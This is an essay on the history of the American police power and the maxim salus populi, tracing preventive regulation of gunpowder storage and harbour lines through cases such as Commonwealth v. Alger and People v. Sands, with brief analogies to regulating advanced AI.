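# The Police Power and Salus Populi: Regulating Dangerous Trades and Property, from Gunpowder to AI

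## What the maxim and the police power mean

The police power is the general power of an American state to regulate persons and property for the sake of health, safety, morals and welfare. Despite the name, it is not specifically about police officers. Nineteenth-century lawyers often rested it on the Latin maxim *salus populi suprema lex*, meaning "the welfare (or safety) of the people is the supreme law." Governments used this power, and comparable statutes in Britain, to limit what people could store, build and manufacture, often before anyone had been hurt. Governments today face a similar choice about whether to restrict the development of dangerous AI before it causes harm.

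A New York State law (*1784 N.Y. Laws 627*) barred shopkeepers in New York City from keeping more than 28 pounds of gunpowder in one place outside the public magazine, a building set apart for storing it. Even the permitted 28 pounds had to be divided among four jugs or canisters. Anyone who broke the rule forfeited the powder. Suppose a careful merchant had bought forty pounds and kept it in a dry cellar for years without injuring anyone. Either the legislature was overriding the merchant's property right, in which case it needed a strong justification and perhaps owed compensation, or owning gunpowder in a crowded town had never included the right to store that much in one place.

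### The maxim from Cicero to the courts

The maxim comes from Cicero's *De Legibus*, a dialogue on laws from about 51 BC that drafts a code for an ideal commonwealth. It appears in the article on the two consuls, the chief magistrates, which gives them supreme command of the army and requires them to treat the people's safety as the highest law. The everyday care of the city and its provisions, which is closer to regulating trades and property, goes to lesser officials, the aediles, in a clause without the maxim. Cicero also wanted limits on the consuls. Later in the dialogue he defends the tribunes, who could obstruct a consul on a citizen's behalf, arguing that unlimited consular power would look despotic to the people.

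WIST (2004), an online collection of quotations, gives five published translations of the passage, dated from 1842 to 2013, and all five render *salus* as "safety". Looser translations use "welfare" or "good". The choice matters because a power to keep people safe is much narrower than a power to make them better off.

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), took the wide reading. The sovereign's office is to procure the safety of the people, and by safety he meant more than "a bare preservation". He included all the other contentments of life that people can acquire by lawful industry without danger to the commonwealth. Hobbes's sovereign has a duty to do this but answers for it only to God. John Locke put the maxim at the head of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) and called it a just and fundamental rule. For Locke, though, rulers held their power in trust, and the people could judge whether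 they had broken it. The maxim could serve either an absolute sovereign or a limited one because it states the purpose of government without specifying who decides what that purpose requires.

Common-law courts applied the idea to property through the doctrine of public necessity, which excuses the destruction of private property to avert an imminent public disaster. Someone who pulled down a house in the path of a fire crossing a town could plead this doctrine. In *Common Regulation*, the historian William Novak (1994) traces early American regulation partly to public necessity and the prerogative of the sovereign. American judges later defended standing rules as well as emergency measures, and Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts gave the best-known defence in *Commonwealth v. Alger* (1851).

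### From "police" to "the police power"

The word "police" has a separate history from the maxim. *The Historical Background of the Police Power* (Legarre 2007) traces it from the Greek *politeia* through Latin and French into English, where by the early eighteenth century it had come to mean the regulation and good order of a community. The Scots adopted the word early, but the English distrusted it as French. Lord Kames's 1757 digest of Scottish statutes used "police" as a heading for rules that every burgh keep ladders for fighting fires and, to encourage the linen trade, that the dead be buried in plain linen made in the kingdom. Adam Smith, lecturing at Glasgow in the 1760s, summed up police as cleanliness, security, and "cheapness or plenty".

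William Blackstone gave the word "police" a settled place in English law. In *Of Offences Against the Public Health, and the Public Police or Economy*, a chapter of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69), he defined public police as "the due regulation and domestic order of the kingdom". He compared the king's subjects to members of a well-governed family, who owe one another good manners and good neighbourhood. He used police as a residual category for offences that harmed society at large but that he had not already covered under public justice, peace, trade or health, such as bigamy, vagrancy, gaming, extravagant dress and nuisances.

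American colonists invoked internal police to resist Parliament. In 1774 the First Continental Congress claimed for each colony an exclusive right to legislate on taxation and "internal polity", a term then interchangeable with "internal police". Two years later, Legarre notes, Maryland and North Carolina declared in their new constitutions that the people of the state had the sole right to regulate its "internal government and police". In 1787 Roger Sherman of Connecticut proposed a guarantee of the states' internal police in the federal Constitution, but the other delegates voted it down. Gouverneur Morris objected that the states' internal police ought to be infringed in many cases, such as paper money. The Tenth Amendment later reserved to the states or the people all powers not delegated to the United States, but did not use the word "police".

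The full phrase "police power" dates from *Brown v. Maryland* in 1827. Maryland required importers to buy a fifty-dollar licence before selling foreign goods by the bale or package. Some importers objected that this was a duty on imports, which the Constitution forbids the states to lay. The state's lawyers warned that if paying the federal duty gave an importer the right to sell, he could bring gunpowder into the middle of a city and the state would be unable to stop him. Chief Justice Marshall ruled for the importers but denied that this followed. The power to direct the removal of gunpowder, he wrote, "is a branch of the police power, which unquestionably remains" with the states. He added that removing or destroying infectious goods fell under the same power.

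This was an aside in a case that the state lost. Around 1900, W. G. Hastings searched American legal and political writing for earlier uses of the term and found none. The term did not come into general legal use until the 1880s, so much of the law that historians now discuss as "police power" developed under other names. Chancellor James Kent of New York, author of the leading American legal treatise of the early nineteenth century, called it the power of regulation.

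### What the power covers

Judges have used "police power" in a broad sense and a narrow one. Chief Justice Roger Taney used the broad sense in the *License Cases* (1847), equating the police powers of a state with "the powers of government inherent in every sovereignty". On that definition, a state exercises its police power when it imposes a quarantine, sets up a court or requires the recording of a deed. The narrow sense covers only laws that protect public health, safety and morals. Legarre finds it taking hold in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a case on the prohibition of alcohol. In 1919 the Supreme Court acknowledged that both meanings were in use.

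Taney's version is useful for little more than distinguishing the states' powers from the federal government's. For the regulation of dangerous property, the narrower sense matters, with "welfare" added to its list of purposes, as many courts did. Its limits become clearer when compared with the other things a government does to people and their goods.

Taxation is the easiest to distinguish from the police power, because a tax raises revenue and a police regulation need not. Marshall relied on this point when he reasoned that an order to move gunpowder out of town could not be a duty on imports, because it "contributes nothing to the revenue".

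Under eminent domain, the government acquires property for public use and pays for it. American lawyers call this a taking, and they also use the word for a restriction so severe that courts treat it as equivalent. The government must compensate the owner for a taking but not for an ordinary regulation, since the owner then keeps the property and loses only some ways of using it. The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf made much the same distinction in 1672, when he divided the sovereign's powers over subjects' goods into laws on their use, taxes, and eminent domain. The line between regulation and taking has caused more litigation than any other part of the subject, because a regulation can leave an owner with title to the property and very little else.

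Criminal law overlaps with the police power. States enforce police regulations by prosecution and fine, and Blackstone treated the whole topic as a branch of criminal law. But a criminal court deals with an offence that a particular person has already committed. Under the police power, a state can also license a dealer, inspect a cargo or hold a ship offshore even when nobody has done anything wrong.

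### Injury and welfare

Before legislatures wrote many such rules, the common law used public nuisance, which covered acts or conditions that endanger or seriously inconvenience the public at large. Blackstone, who used the older name "common nuisance", also included neglecting something that the common good requires. An offensive trade that troubled one neighbour was a private nuisance, and the neighbour could sue. If the trade troubled the whole town, the remedy was a public prosecution, and a person could be indicted just for keeping pigs in a city. Blackstone thought it would be unreasonable to give every inhabitant a separate lawsuit over a shared harm.

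Nuisance law rests on a second Latin maxim, *sic utere tuo ut alienum non laedas* (use your own property so as not to injure another's). It limits each owner to protect everyone else's equal enjoyment of their property, and anyone who invokes it must show an injury or the threat of one. *Salus populi* is a less demanding standard, since the restriction need only serve the community.

Kent wrote, in a passage that Legarre reprints, that the government may forbid slaughterhouses, deposits of gunpowder, steam-driven cars, buildings of combustible material and burials "in the midst of dense masses of population". His reasons were that people ought to use their property so as not to injure their neighbours, and that "private interests must be made subservient to the general interests of the ...". In 1873 the Supreme Court quoted the passage in the *Slaughter-House Cases* and equated the power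 Kent described with the police power.

The first reason alone can justify every item on Kent's list, provided that "injury" includes a serious risk of injury. Storing forty pounds of powder endangers the people next door even if it never explodes. In other cases, only the second reason applies. Emmerich de Vattel, a Swiss jurist whom Americans of the founding generation read closely, held that a sovereign whose country was short of corn could forbid landowners to plant vines in fields fit for tillage, though the vines would injure nobody. The Scottish rule on burial linen helped weavers and protected no neighbour. When a town pulls down a sound house in the path of a fire, the owner has done nothing wrong.

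A welfare principle can justify all three measures, whereas a no-injury principle can justify each only with difficulty. The welfare principle's breadth is also a problem, because almost any law serves somebody's idea of the general good. Vattel himself was willing to have the prince attend "even to the private life of the citizens" to suppress vice. A judge who upholds a gunpowder law because it prevents injury commits the court to little, but upholding it on the ground of welfare means accepting a premise that would support many other laws, some unrelated to danger.

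### American states and the British Parliament

Americans needed a doctrine of the police power because of how their constitutions limit legislatures. A state legislature can legislate on any subject without a specific grant of power, so long as it respects the limits in its own constitution and the federal one. Congress has only the powers that the federal Constitution lists, although it regulates a great deal through its authority over interstate commerce. The Supreme Court repeated in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), when it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, that a general police power belongs to the states. American courts can refuse to enforce a statute that crosses a constitutional limit. Once owners began asking them to do so, judges had to explain what a legislature may do to property without crossing those limits, and "police power" became the name for their answer.

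Under the British constitution, no court could set aside an Act of Parliament for taking away too much of an owner's liberty, so nobody had to show that a restriction fell under a recognised head of power. English law therefore dealt with dangers one at a time. Blackstone's chapter includes separate statutes for people infected with plague, ships from infected ports, and adulterated wine. Parliament declared making and selling fireworks a common nuisance because of the danger to thatched and timber buildings. It later prohibited making, keeping or carrying too much gunpowder in one place or vehicle, without calling this a nuisance. Lotteries show how freely Parliament could act. It declared all of them public nuisances under William III, then found state lotteries a useful way to raise money, and in 1779 began to license the offices that sold the tickets.

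Regulation continued in this way through the nineteenth century, trade by trade. British owners who wanted protection had to seek it from Parliament, in the wording of a bill or a clause on compensation. As a result, American law reports are full of judges reasoning about the nature of property and the people's welfare, while the British sources deal much more with statutes, inspectors and their schedules, and contain less theory.

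### Novak's thesis

*The People's Welfare* (Novak 1996), which takes its title from the maxim, brought the American material back into general discussion. Drawing on more than a thousand court cases and the leading legal and political texts of the period, Novak argues that nineteenth-century Americans lived in a "well-regulated society", in which by-laws, statutes and common-law rules governed public safety, the economy, public property, morality and health. He rejects the belief that their government left them and their property alone. In the earlier *Common Regulation*, he had argued that early American constitutional thought treated rights as part of a well-ordered society, and regulation as part of what made such a society possible, rather than weighing private rights against public values as modern courts do. On that view, a New York merchant in 1784 had no right to keep more than twenty-eight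 pounds of powder, so the legislature's limit did not override any right.

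## How courts justified rules made before any injury

A preventive rule forbids an activity because of its risk, so an owner prosecuted under one can offer the obvious defence that nobody was hurt. American judges had to explain why this defence should fail. Chief Justice Shaw gave the fullest explanation in *Commonwealth v. Alger*, a case about a wharf.

### The line in Boston harbour

Cyrus Alger, an iron manufacturer, had already filled in tidal flats in South Boston for his ironworks, according to the local chronology *When and Where in Boston*. In 1843 he began a wharf on flats that he owned. The agreed statement of facts in *Commonwealth v. Alger* records that he had built one wall nearly to the channel, but had not finished the wharf, when the state drew a line across the flats in 1847. He then added a triangular piece beyond the line. It stood on his own land, above the low-water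 mark, and both sides agreed that it was "no injury to navigation".

The line came from one of several Massachusetts statutes passed since 1837 to keep the harbour open. It barred any wharf or pier from ever extending past the line into tide water. Breaking the rule was a misdemeanour, and the structure could be removed as a public nuisance. A jury found Alger guilty, and the trial judge, who thought the legal questions doubtful and important, sent the case to the state's highest court.

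Alger argued that his wharf obstructed no boats and that a law keeping him from the most profitable use of his land was in effect a taking.

In *Commonwealth v. Alger*, Shaw first held that Alger fully owned the land he had built on. English common law gave the Crown the shore between high and low water, but a colonial ordinance of the 1640s had changed this in Massachusetts. It extended private title down to the low-water mark for up to a hundred rods (1,650 feet), so long as owners did not "stop or hinder the passage of boats". Shaw held that the ordinance gave full ownership rather than, as some had suggested, a permission that the government could withdraw.

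Full ownership, however, did not entitle him to use the land in any way he liked. Every owner, Shaw wrote, holds property "under the implied liability" that the law may regulate its use, to keep it from injuring other owners or the community. In his examples, the owner of a vacant city lot might profit most from a large wooden building covered in shingles, a warehouse owner could save on transport by storing gunpowder among other buildings, and a landlord might get a higher rent from a smallpox hospital. The law forbids these uses because they are harmful, not because the public wants the property for itself, as it does when it takes land for a road. The public therefore owes the owners no compensation. Shaw admitted that it was often difficult to decide whether a particular law prevented a harmful use or took property for the public.

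This answered the claim for compensation, but it did not justify convicting Alger. Shingled roofs and stores of gunpowder endanger the neighbours, whereas Alger's wharf, on the agreed facts, had not obstructed anyone.

### The powder-magazine argument

To close the gap, Shaw asked how far a powder magazine must stand from a village. Taken together with what he wrote about Alger's own wharf, his argument runs as follows:

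1. People in a populous place have a right not to live close to dangerous trades, and landowners have a matching duty. Anyone who builds a magazine so near a village that it is actually dangerous commits a public nuisance, even if no statute mentions magazines.
2. That duty is too vague to follow. Everybody might agree that 200 feet is too near and that 2,000 feet is not, but nobody can know where between them the limit lies.
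3. People need to know the limit in advance. The tradesman has to choose a site before spending money on it, and housebuilders have to know how far to keep from works that are already there.
4. Trials cannot supply the limit. It is hard to decide whether one particular structure is a nuisance, and the verdict gives no rule for the next one.
5. The legislature may therefore fix a distance and punish anyone who builds within it.
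6. The accused cannot escape by proving that this particular magazine was harmless, because then every case would again turn on the question that the statute was passed to settle.

The same reasoning applied to Alger, with his wharf in place of the magazine and the shipping channel in place of the village. The court had to decide only whether he had built past the line after the legislature drew it. Shaw wrote that the absence of any obstruction "can afford no defence". Lawyers call such offences *mala prohibita*, acts that are wrong because the law forbids them, whether or not they are wrong in themselves.

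Shaw did not apply the rule retroactively. Anything Alger had built beyond the line before the statute was lawful unless it was an actual nuisance, and punishing him for it would have been unconstitutional. Shaw also praised an act of 1741 that made mill owners open passages in their dams for salmon, shad and alewives. Owners whose dams dated from before 1709 had to comply too, but the act reimbursed them for the initial cost of the work. He thought this showed a "just regard for private rights", although the public's claim to the fish was older than the statute.

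### Where the range itself is in dispute

Suppose the legislature sets the minimum distance at 1,000 feet and a merchant builds a magazine at 900. Perhaps 800 feet would have been safe, in which case the merchant has committed an offence without endangering anyone. Under Shaw's argument, the merchant can still be punished. This is reasonable because any fixed distance will rule out some harmless magazines, and the merchant could have avoided the penalty by building a little further out. The merchant also benefits, since Shaw expected the law to allow the trade beyond the line.

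Shaw's argument depends on agreement about both ends of the range. Everyone accepts that 200 feet is too near, and therefore that magazines are dangerous and their owners already have a duty to keep them at a distance. The statute only makes that duty exact. Everyone also accepts that 2,000 feet is far enough, so the trade can still operate somewhere. A legislature that chose 5,000 feet would need some other justification, since nobody in Shaw's example thinks a magazine at 3,000 feet is too near.

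Now suppose people also disagree about the range. Some think a magazine is safe at 50 feet, and others think no distance is enough. Opinion on advanced AI is divided in much the same way. A definite rule would be as useful as before, but that is no reason to prefer a ban, because a statute allowing magazines everywhere would be just as definite. To choose between them, the legislature has to judge how likely an explosion is and which mistake would be worse.

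A supporter of the ban could reply that if some informed people believe no distance is safe, a total ban is within the range of reasonable disagreement, and the legislature would be choosing from that range just as it does when it picks 1,000 feet. I think this is partly right, but it requires some way to tell which opinions are reasonable. Otherwise, a small group could extend the range to include a ban just by being frightened enough. Shaw did not need such a test because everybody in his example agreed about the ends of the range.

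Shaw gave a separate reason that could support a ban, which was that the legislature is entitled to decide. He wrote that legislators should impose only the restraints that were "in their judgment strictly necessary" to protect the rights of others. Holmes went further for the same court in *Commonwealth v. Parks* (1892). He wrote that the legislature could "move the line either way" and make things nuisances that had not been nuisances before, within constitutional limits "not exactly determined". On this view, a legislature can ban something even when people disagree about whether it is dangerous. But this argument is about who should decide, so the case for banning something whose danger is disputed still has to come from evidence about the danger.

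### What the restricted owner gets back

Shaw also considered how the harbour law spread its burden. If the state had stopped only one owner along the shore, he wrote, the complaint of a taking would have been "much more formidable". A single long wharf slows the current past its neighbours, and mud builds up around them. If every owner has to stop at a well-chosen line, all the wharves get the same current and depth of water. The rule that stopped Alger from building further out therefore also protected his wharf from silt caused by his neighbours' wharves.

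New York's Supreme Court had already used this idea in *Vanderbilt v. Adams* (1827). A harbour master ordered Vanderbilt, who commanded the steamboat *Thistle*, to move along at a wharf on the North River and make room for another steamboat, the *Legislator*. Vanderbilt refused, and state law set a fifty-dollar penalty for refusing. He argued that the wharf was private property, which he leased, and that the state had no business deciding which boats lay there.

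In *Vanderbilt v. Adams*, Woodworth upheld the order. He wrote that every public regulation in a city limits what owners could do before, but the law does not count this as an injury because the individual "as well as others, is supposed to be benefited". A crowded harbour with no one in control would be worse for every captain, including Vanderbilt. Woodworth thought the same reasoning explained why a city could forbid an owner to build in wood, since the owner may still build in brick or stone and everyone is safer.

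This reasoning works well for harbours, where the captain who makes room today may need room tomorrow, but less well when one person bears most of the cost. A powder merchant who has to move the business out of town gains a little safety as a resident, as does everyone else in town, but only the merchant pays for a new building and longer journeys. The state therefore has to justify that rule by the danger to the neighbours. Woodworth's wording shows this weakness, because he said the owner is "supposed" to benefit without asking whether the owner really did. He used the same reasoning to defend laws that put a road through someone's undeveloped land without paying the owner, whose share of the benefit might be very small.

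He said the court would not uphold the power beyond "a necessary police regulation", and he pointed out that the order moved the boat only a few feet and left it with a berth. The case is therefore weak support for anything much more burdensome.

### From preventing injury to promoting welfare

The *Thistle* was in the way, but nothing in the opinion suggests that it was dangerous. Other judges of the period also described the police power as extending well beyond danger.

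Vermont's legislature required railroads to install cattle guards, barriers that keep farm animals off the track. In *Thorpe v. Rutland & Burlington Railroad* (1855), the company objected that its charter was older than the requirement. Chief Justice Isaac Redfield ruled against it. He wrote that the state could restrain ordinary people for the sake of "the general comfort, health and prosperity of the state", and that a corporation was in no better position. A cattle guard prevents injuries, so Redfield could have decided the case without mentioning prosperity. But he had denied in *Nelson v. Vermont & Canada Railroad* (1854) that the legislature could impose new burdens on a railroad that were "merely and exclusively of private interest" and had nothing to do with general security or good order.

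Taney's definition was wider still, covering everything a sovereign state may do. It comes from the Supreme Court's *License Cases* (1847), which concerned laws in Massachusetts, Rhode Island and New Hampshire that banned the sale of spirits in small quantities without a licence. In the New Hampshire case, the sellers had bought a barrel of gin in Boston and sold it in Dover. They argued that the law interfered with commerce between the states, which the Constitution places under Congress's control. New Hampshire's side compared the law to state controls on gunpowder, infected goods and obscene books. The Court upheld all three laws, but the justices gave different reasons, and Taney spoke only for himself. He had argued Maryland's losing side in *Brown v. Maryland* twenty years earlier, and now said the Court had decided that case correctly.

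The encyclopedia entry *License Cases 5 Howard 504 (1847)* criticizes Taney for defining the police power "promiscuously". His broad definition caused little trouble in that case, because the sellers objected that the wrong government was regulating them. But the definition does not answer an owner who complains of too much regulation.

In *The Police Power in Our Republic's First Century*, a chapter of *Good Governing*, the legal scholar Daniel Rodriguez argues that cases like these reflect a gradual change. In his account, the earliest decisions treated the police power as a public version of *sic utere*, the rule against using property to injure others. Legislatures were mostly adding to the common law of nuisance, and the police power might have remained a minor supplement to it. Over the century, courts moved towards *salus populi*, accepting laws that served some public purpose whether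 or not the owner was doing anything wrong. Rodriguez finds an early sign of this in the phrase "good order", which a Maine court used in 1835 to uphold strict limits on wooden buildings. In his account, judges had once seen legislation mainly as a statement of wrongs that the common law already recognised, but by the time of *Alger* they saw it as a way to plan for problems that had not yet arisen.

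I find the general direction plausible, but the cases don't divide neatly into an early period and a late one. Rodriguez puts *Vanderbilt* in the early group and describes the boat as dangerously docked. The opinion describes a boat taking up space, and Woodworth relied on order in the harbour and the benefit of all, which sounds much closer to *salus populi*. As late as 1882, the Supreme Court of New Jersey still called the police power "the mere application to the whole community" of *sic utere*, then quoted Redfield on comfort, health and prosperity, apparently without noticing any conflict. *Alger* contains both ideas within two pages. Shaw defined the power as one to make reasonable laws for the "good and welfare of the commonwealth", then illustrated it entirely with harmful uses of property. Judges seem to have had both justifications available from early on, and often they did not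 have to choose between them.

Rodriguez also defends Shaw against the scholar Marcus Dubber, who traces the police power in *Alger* to the prerogative of the English king and considers it essentially unlimited. Rodriguez replies that Shaw used royal history to explain the public's right of navigation, and that the power to regulate came from the state constitution. The opinion supports Rodriguez. Shaw wrote that the constitution gave the legislature this power, and he refused to let the legislature punish Alger for anything he had built before the statute.

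### How much depends on the tide

Rodriguez thinks the result was unremarkable because Alger's land was unusual. Under English law, the king could sell the soil of the shore, but he could not sell the public's right to sail over it without Parliament. The Massachusetts ordinance had kept a similar right for boats. Shaw therefore held that shoreland was "more especially subject to some reasonable restraints" than other property, and he saw "little occasion" to restrict farmland in the interior. A later court could have read *Alger* as a decision only about tidal land.

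The tide explains only why the public had a right to pass over Alger's flats, and he had not interfered with that right. Rodriguez's summary of the facts obscures this. It describes a city ordinance and a wharf that, according to the city of Cambridge, interfered with navigation on the Charles River. In the opinion, the law is a state statute, and the wharf is in Boston harbour and obstructs nobody. If Alger had blocked the channel, Shaw could have convicted him under the old law of nuisance. Because he had not, Shaw needed the argument about fixed lines to reach his result, so it was more than a passing remark.

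Shaw also extended that argument beyond the shore. He thought the legislature could set a precise rule wherever the public had a general right and an owner had a duty to respect it, and his main example was a gunpowder magazine near a village. In *Inhabitants of Watertown v. Mayo* (1872), the same court considered a statute that restricted where a man could carry on his trade, and declared that "all rights to the use and enjoyment of property" were subject to the police power.

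## Limits on storing gunpowder

New York City set a fixed limit on stored gunpowder almost ninety years before Shaw used the example of a powder magazine to defend such limits. An ordinance in the City of New York's *Laws, Statutes, Ordinances and Constitutions* (1763) let people living within two miles of City Hall keep up to 28 pounds in a house, shop or cellar. Anything more had to go to a magazine the city had built on an island in the Fresh Water, a pond near the town. Each offence carried a fine of £10 in New York money.

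After independence, the state legislature took over regulating gunpowder storage. New York's 1784 act kept the 28-pound limit and the magazine, but applied to places less than a mile north of City Hall. It also required powder to be kept in four jugs or canisters holding at most seven pounds each, and added forfeiture as a penalty. A fuller version in the New York Legislature's *Laws of the State of New York* (1788) added heavier penalties and powers of search.

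### What each part of the rule did

The cap on quantity limited how large an explosion any one building could cause. Neither the 1763 ordinance nor the 1788 act explains why the cap was twenty-eight pounds. That was a quarter of a hundredweight, a standard commercial measure, so the lawmakers probably chose it as a convenient amount that a shop could work with. The cap applied to each place, not each owner, so a merchant could own a ton of powder as long as it was stored in the magazine.

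Separate containers reduced the danger from the powder that stayed in the shop. The acts give no reason for requiring them either, but an accident while someone was pouring from one jug would at first involve seven pounds of powder instead of 28. One person can also carry seven pounds out of a burning building.

The rule applied only south of a line a mile north of City Hall, where an explosion would kill the most people. New York then occupied the southern end of Manhattan, so the line included the town but not the farms. The legislature moved the line as the city grew. By 1846 it ran along Forty-second Street, and the rule south of it had become much harsher. The opinion in *Cathcart v. the Fire Department of New York* quotes a section that banned keeping "any quantity" of gunpowder in a house, store or other place, with a $500 fine for each offence.

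Merchants could lawfully keep the rest of their powder by paying to store it in the magazine. Under the 1763 ordinance, the city licensed a "good, sober, discreet" inhabitant to run the magazine and attend it for two hours each morning and two each afternoon. The keeper gave a receipt recording the marks and numbers of the casks, and was liable to the owner for any loss except by lightning or another unavoidable accident. Storage cost three shillings a barrel for anything up to a year, plus a shilling for handling and for turning the powder every month. A keeper who overcharged or missed the hours paid a penalty of forty shillings.

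The penalties changed the most. A flat £10 fine hardly deters a large dealer, because it is the same for thirty pounds of powder as for three thousand, whereas the loss from forfeiture grows with the amount of powder. The 1788 act kept forfeiture and added a penalty of £50 per hundredweight, prorated for smaller amounts. The careful merchant with forty pounds in a dry cellar would have lost the powder and owed nearly £18, if the court counted all forty pounds.

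New York also paid private citizens to enforce these rules. Half of each fine under the ordinance went to the informer and half to the poor. The 1788 act let anyone sue for the penalty within two months of the offence. It also required carriers to move powder through the streets in tight casks inside leather covers. Anyone who found powder being carted without them could seize it and keep it after a conviction.

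The mayor, the recorder or two aldermen could also issue a warrant to search any building for gunpowder by day if an inhabitant swore to a reasonable suspicion. Whoever found the powder had twelve hours to take it to a magazine, where it stayed until the magistrates decided whether the owner had forfeited it. To prevent abuse, the legislature forbade anyone to use such a warrant to enter a house and serve a civil claim. Maryland's law for Baltimore went further by requiring a justice to issue a warrant once someone had sworn to probable cause. In New York, a fireman who found more than 28 pounds of powder during a fire or an alarm could seize it without a warrant and keep it once the magistrates had condemned it.

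### Other American ports and London

Other ports combined the same measures differently. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Laws Enacted in the First Sitting of the Eighth General Assembly* (1783) set a limit of thirty pounds within two miles of Philadelphia, and offenders forfeited the excess and paid £20. Its rule on incoming powder exempted importers with a special license from the state's president and council. New Hampshire's *1786 N.H. Laws 383-84* allowed the people of Portsmouth only ten pounds, in a tin canister.

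Boston relied heavily on central storage. An early provincial law in the Massachusetts General Court's *Acts and Laws, Passed by the Great and General Court or Assembly* made retailers keep their permitted stock in brass or tin, and allowed the confiscation of powder on any ship aground at a wharf. *1801 Mass. Acts 507-08* required all gunpowder landed at the port to go to the town's powder house "and not elsewhere". New York's 1788 act similarly required ships' commanders to land their powder by small boat within 24 hours of arriving and before tying up at a wharf.

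London's limits were much looser. WARGM's *History of Explosives Legislation*, an account of the British acts up to modern times, dates the serious regulation of storage from 1719, when Parliament barred anyone from keeping more than 600 pounds of gunpowder in London, Westminster or their suburbs, or within three miles of the Tower or St James's Palace. Dealers responded by dividing their warehouses into small compartments and filling each one. In 1725 Parliament prohibited this and cut the limit to 200 pounds. New York's cap on "any one place" invited the same evasion. New York tried to be more exact in its 1788 act by listing "any one place, house, store or out-house", but a dealer with several buildings could still fill each of them to the limit.

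An act of 1749 limited loads of gunpowder to 2,000 pounds in a cart and 5,000 in a boat. In 1772 Parliament banned stamp mills, which pounded the ingredients, and limited each pair of millstones to forty pounds at a time. The Crown's mills, including the large factory at Waltham Abbey, were exempt. In 1860 Parliament required lightning rods on manufacturers' magazines, but the act proved difficult to enforce.

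On 1 October 1864 two barges loading powder at Erith, on the Thames east of London, blew up and set off the magazine beside them. Colonel Moody of the Royal Engineers then inspected the other magazines nearby. A public path ran two yards from their doors, and he found one door open with nobody in charge. He saw a man walk past smoking a pipe, and reported that boys went from door to door selling matches. Moving powder into magazines is therefore not enough if nobody checks how the owners run them. Another officer, Colonel Boxer, reported the following January that firms could not be expected to take costly precautions unless the law imposed them on every competitor. Parliament did not act on such advice until the Explosives Act of 1875, after another barge had exploded on the Regent's Canal.

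### When possession was enough

New York's courts enforced the limit without asking whether the powder was dangerous. Foote, a merchant, had taken gunpowder into a store to pack it for sale in Mobile, Alabama. The fire department sued him under an 1830 act. Foote argued that the act did not apply to powder that was only passing through, since the packing was done diligently and in good faith.

Cowen rejected this argument in *Foote v. Fire Department* (1843). The act covered "every act of possession", whether or not the owner meant to send the powder on at once, except for powder travelling through the streets in the prescribed packaging. Foote had powder in the store, and "the statute declared he should not have it there." The sale to another state did not help Foote, because Cowen regarded the act as a "mere police regulation" that did not interfere with Congress's power over interstate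 commerce. In 1841 the legislature had made an exception for cases like Foote's, but Cowen held that this had not repealed the section on which the lawsuit was based.

Such a strict rule makes the statute's wording very important. In *Cathcart*, a fire warden had seized powder from a schooner moored at a pier south of Forty-second Street. One judge thought that the ship's hold was a "place" within the 1846 act, and that powder at a wharf threatened the city about as much as powder in a shop. But the act also allowed ships to load powder under certain conditions, and enough of the other judges read those clauses differently that the court reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial.

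### Gunpowder without a statute

In 1806, no statute limited gunpowder storage in Brooklyn. A prosecutor had to show that stored powder was a public nuisance, and the English precedents gave little help. In *Rex v. Taylor* (1742), the court of King's Bench allowed a prosecution on sworn statements that the defendant's large stock of gunpowder endangered the local church and houses. The report does not describe the building or any precautions. In an older case, the defendant had kept several barrels in a house at Brentford for a few days at a time until they could go on to London. There, Chief Justice Holt ruled that a conviction required "apparent danger, or mischief already done".

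In *People v. Sands* (1806), the defendants kept fifty barrels of gunpowder in Brooklyn near houses and a public street. A Queens County jury acquitted them after hearing evidence that the building was brick, made for storing powder and fitted with lightning rods. Only one witness had ever heard of a magazine exploding. On a second indictment, the trial court told a Kings County jury that a powder house in that position was a nuisance however well its owners built or ran it, and the jury convicted. The New York Supreme Court threw out the conviction by three votes to one because the indictment did not allege carelessness.

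Justice Livingston, who had presided at the trial, gave the most practical argument for the defendants. He reasoned that since people may lawfully make and sell gunpowder, they must be able to store it somewhere. If a mere possibility of injury made storage a crime, only very small quantities would be legal. He thought a shopkeeper's retail stock was more dangerous than a large magazine, because people enter a magazine only by day and take great care, knowing that they would be the first to die. If magazines had to be in the wilderness, the expense of transport and the danger of robbery would discourage anyone from building them, and people would store powder in less suitable buildings.

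Chief Justice Kent also drew on the English statute of 1719, which made it unlawful to keep more than 600 pounds of gunpowder in London from a certain date. This suggests that it had been lawful before. He added that "the fears of mankind will not alone create a nuisance".

Justice Spencer dissented. He argued that the existence of a statute proved little, because Parliament and the legislature had often added penalties to what was already a common-law crime. He thought nobody could doubt that a powder mill in the middle of a large town would be illegal even without a statute. Careful owners could still have an accident, and lightning could strike their building. He left the quantity and the place to the jury, but pointed to New York's 28-pound rule as the legislature's opinion of how much was too much.

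Livingston compared how likely a shop and a magazine were to explode, but hardly considered how much more damage the magazine would do. Fifty barrels could be less likely to explode than one small keg and still be the greater danger to the street. His warning about driving powder into worse places is a stronger argument, but New York's system largely addressed it. The city limited private stocks and provided a magazine, so merchants did not have to choose between building their own magazines in the wilderness and hiding powder at home.

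The case left open what would count as carelessness, but a fire in Syracuse provided a clear example. *Heeg v. Licht* (1878), decided by New York's Supreme Court, gives the facts of the resulting case, *Myers v. Malcolm* (1844). The village trustees had told the defendants to remove about 600 pounds of powder from the loft of a store. The defendants moved it to the upper floor of a wooden carpenter's shop, near a lumber yard and several houses. The shop caught fire and the powder exploded, killing several people and injuring the plaintiff. Chief Justice Nelson thought a jury could well find that keeping so much powder in such a building was a public nuisance, in which case the plaintiff could recover damages without separately proving negligence. Nelson's court nevertheless ordered a new trial because the trial judge had admitted improper evidence.

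Courts then disagreed about how much care was enough. In *Bradley v. People* (1866), Foster agreed that careless storage was a nuisance and that the evidence justified a conviction. But he ordered a new trial because the prosecution had asked an army veteran how to build a magazine. The veteran described a timber frame built without nails and covered with several feet of earth, which soldiers entered in their stocking feet. Foster feared that a jury would hold merchants to this standard, which few could afford to meet. Kentucky's highest court had refused in 1858 to act against a powder house because it considered the danger "more imaginary than real".

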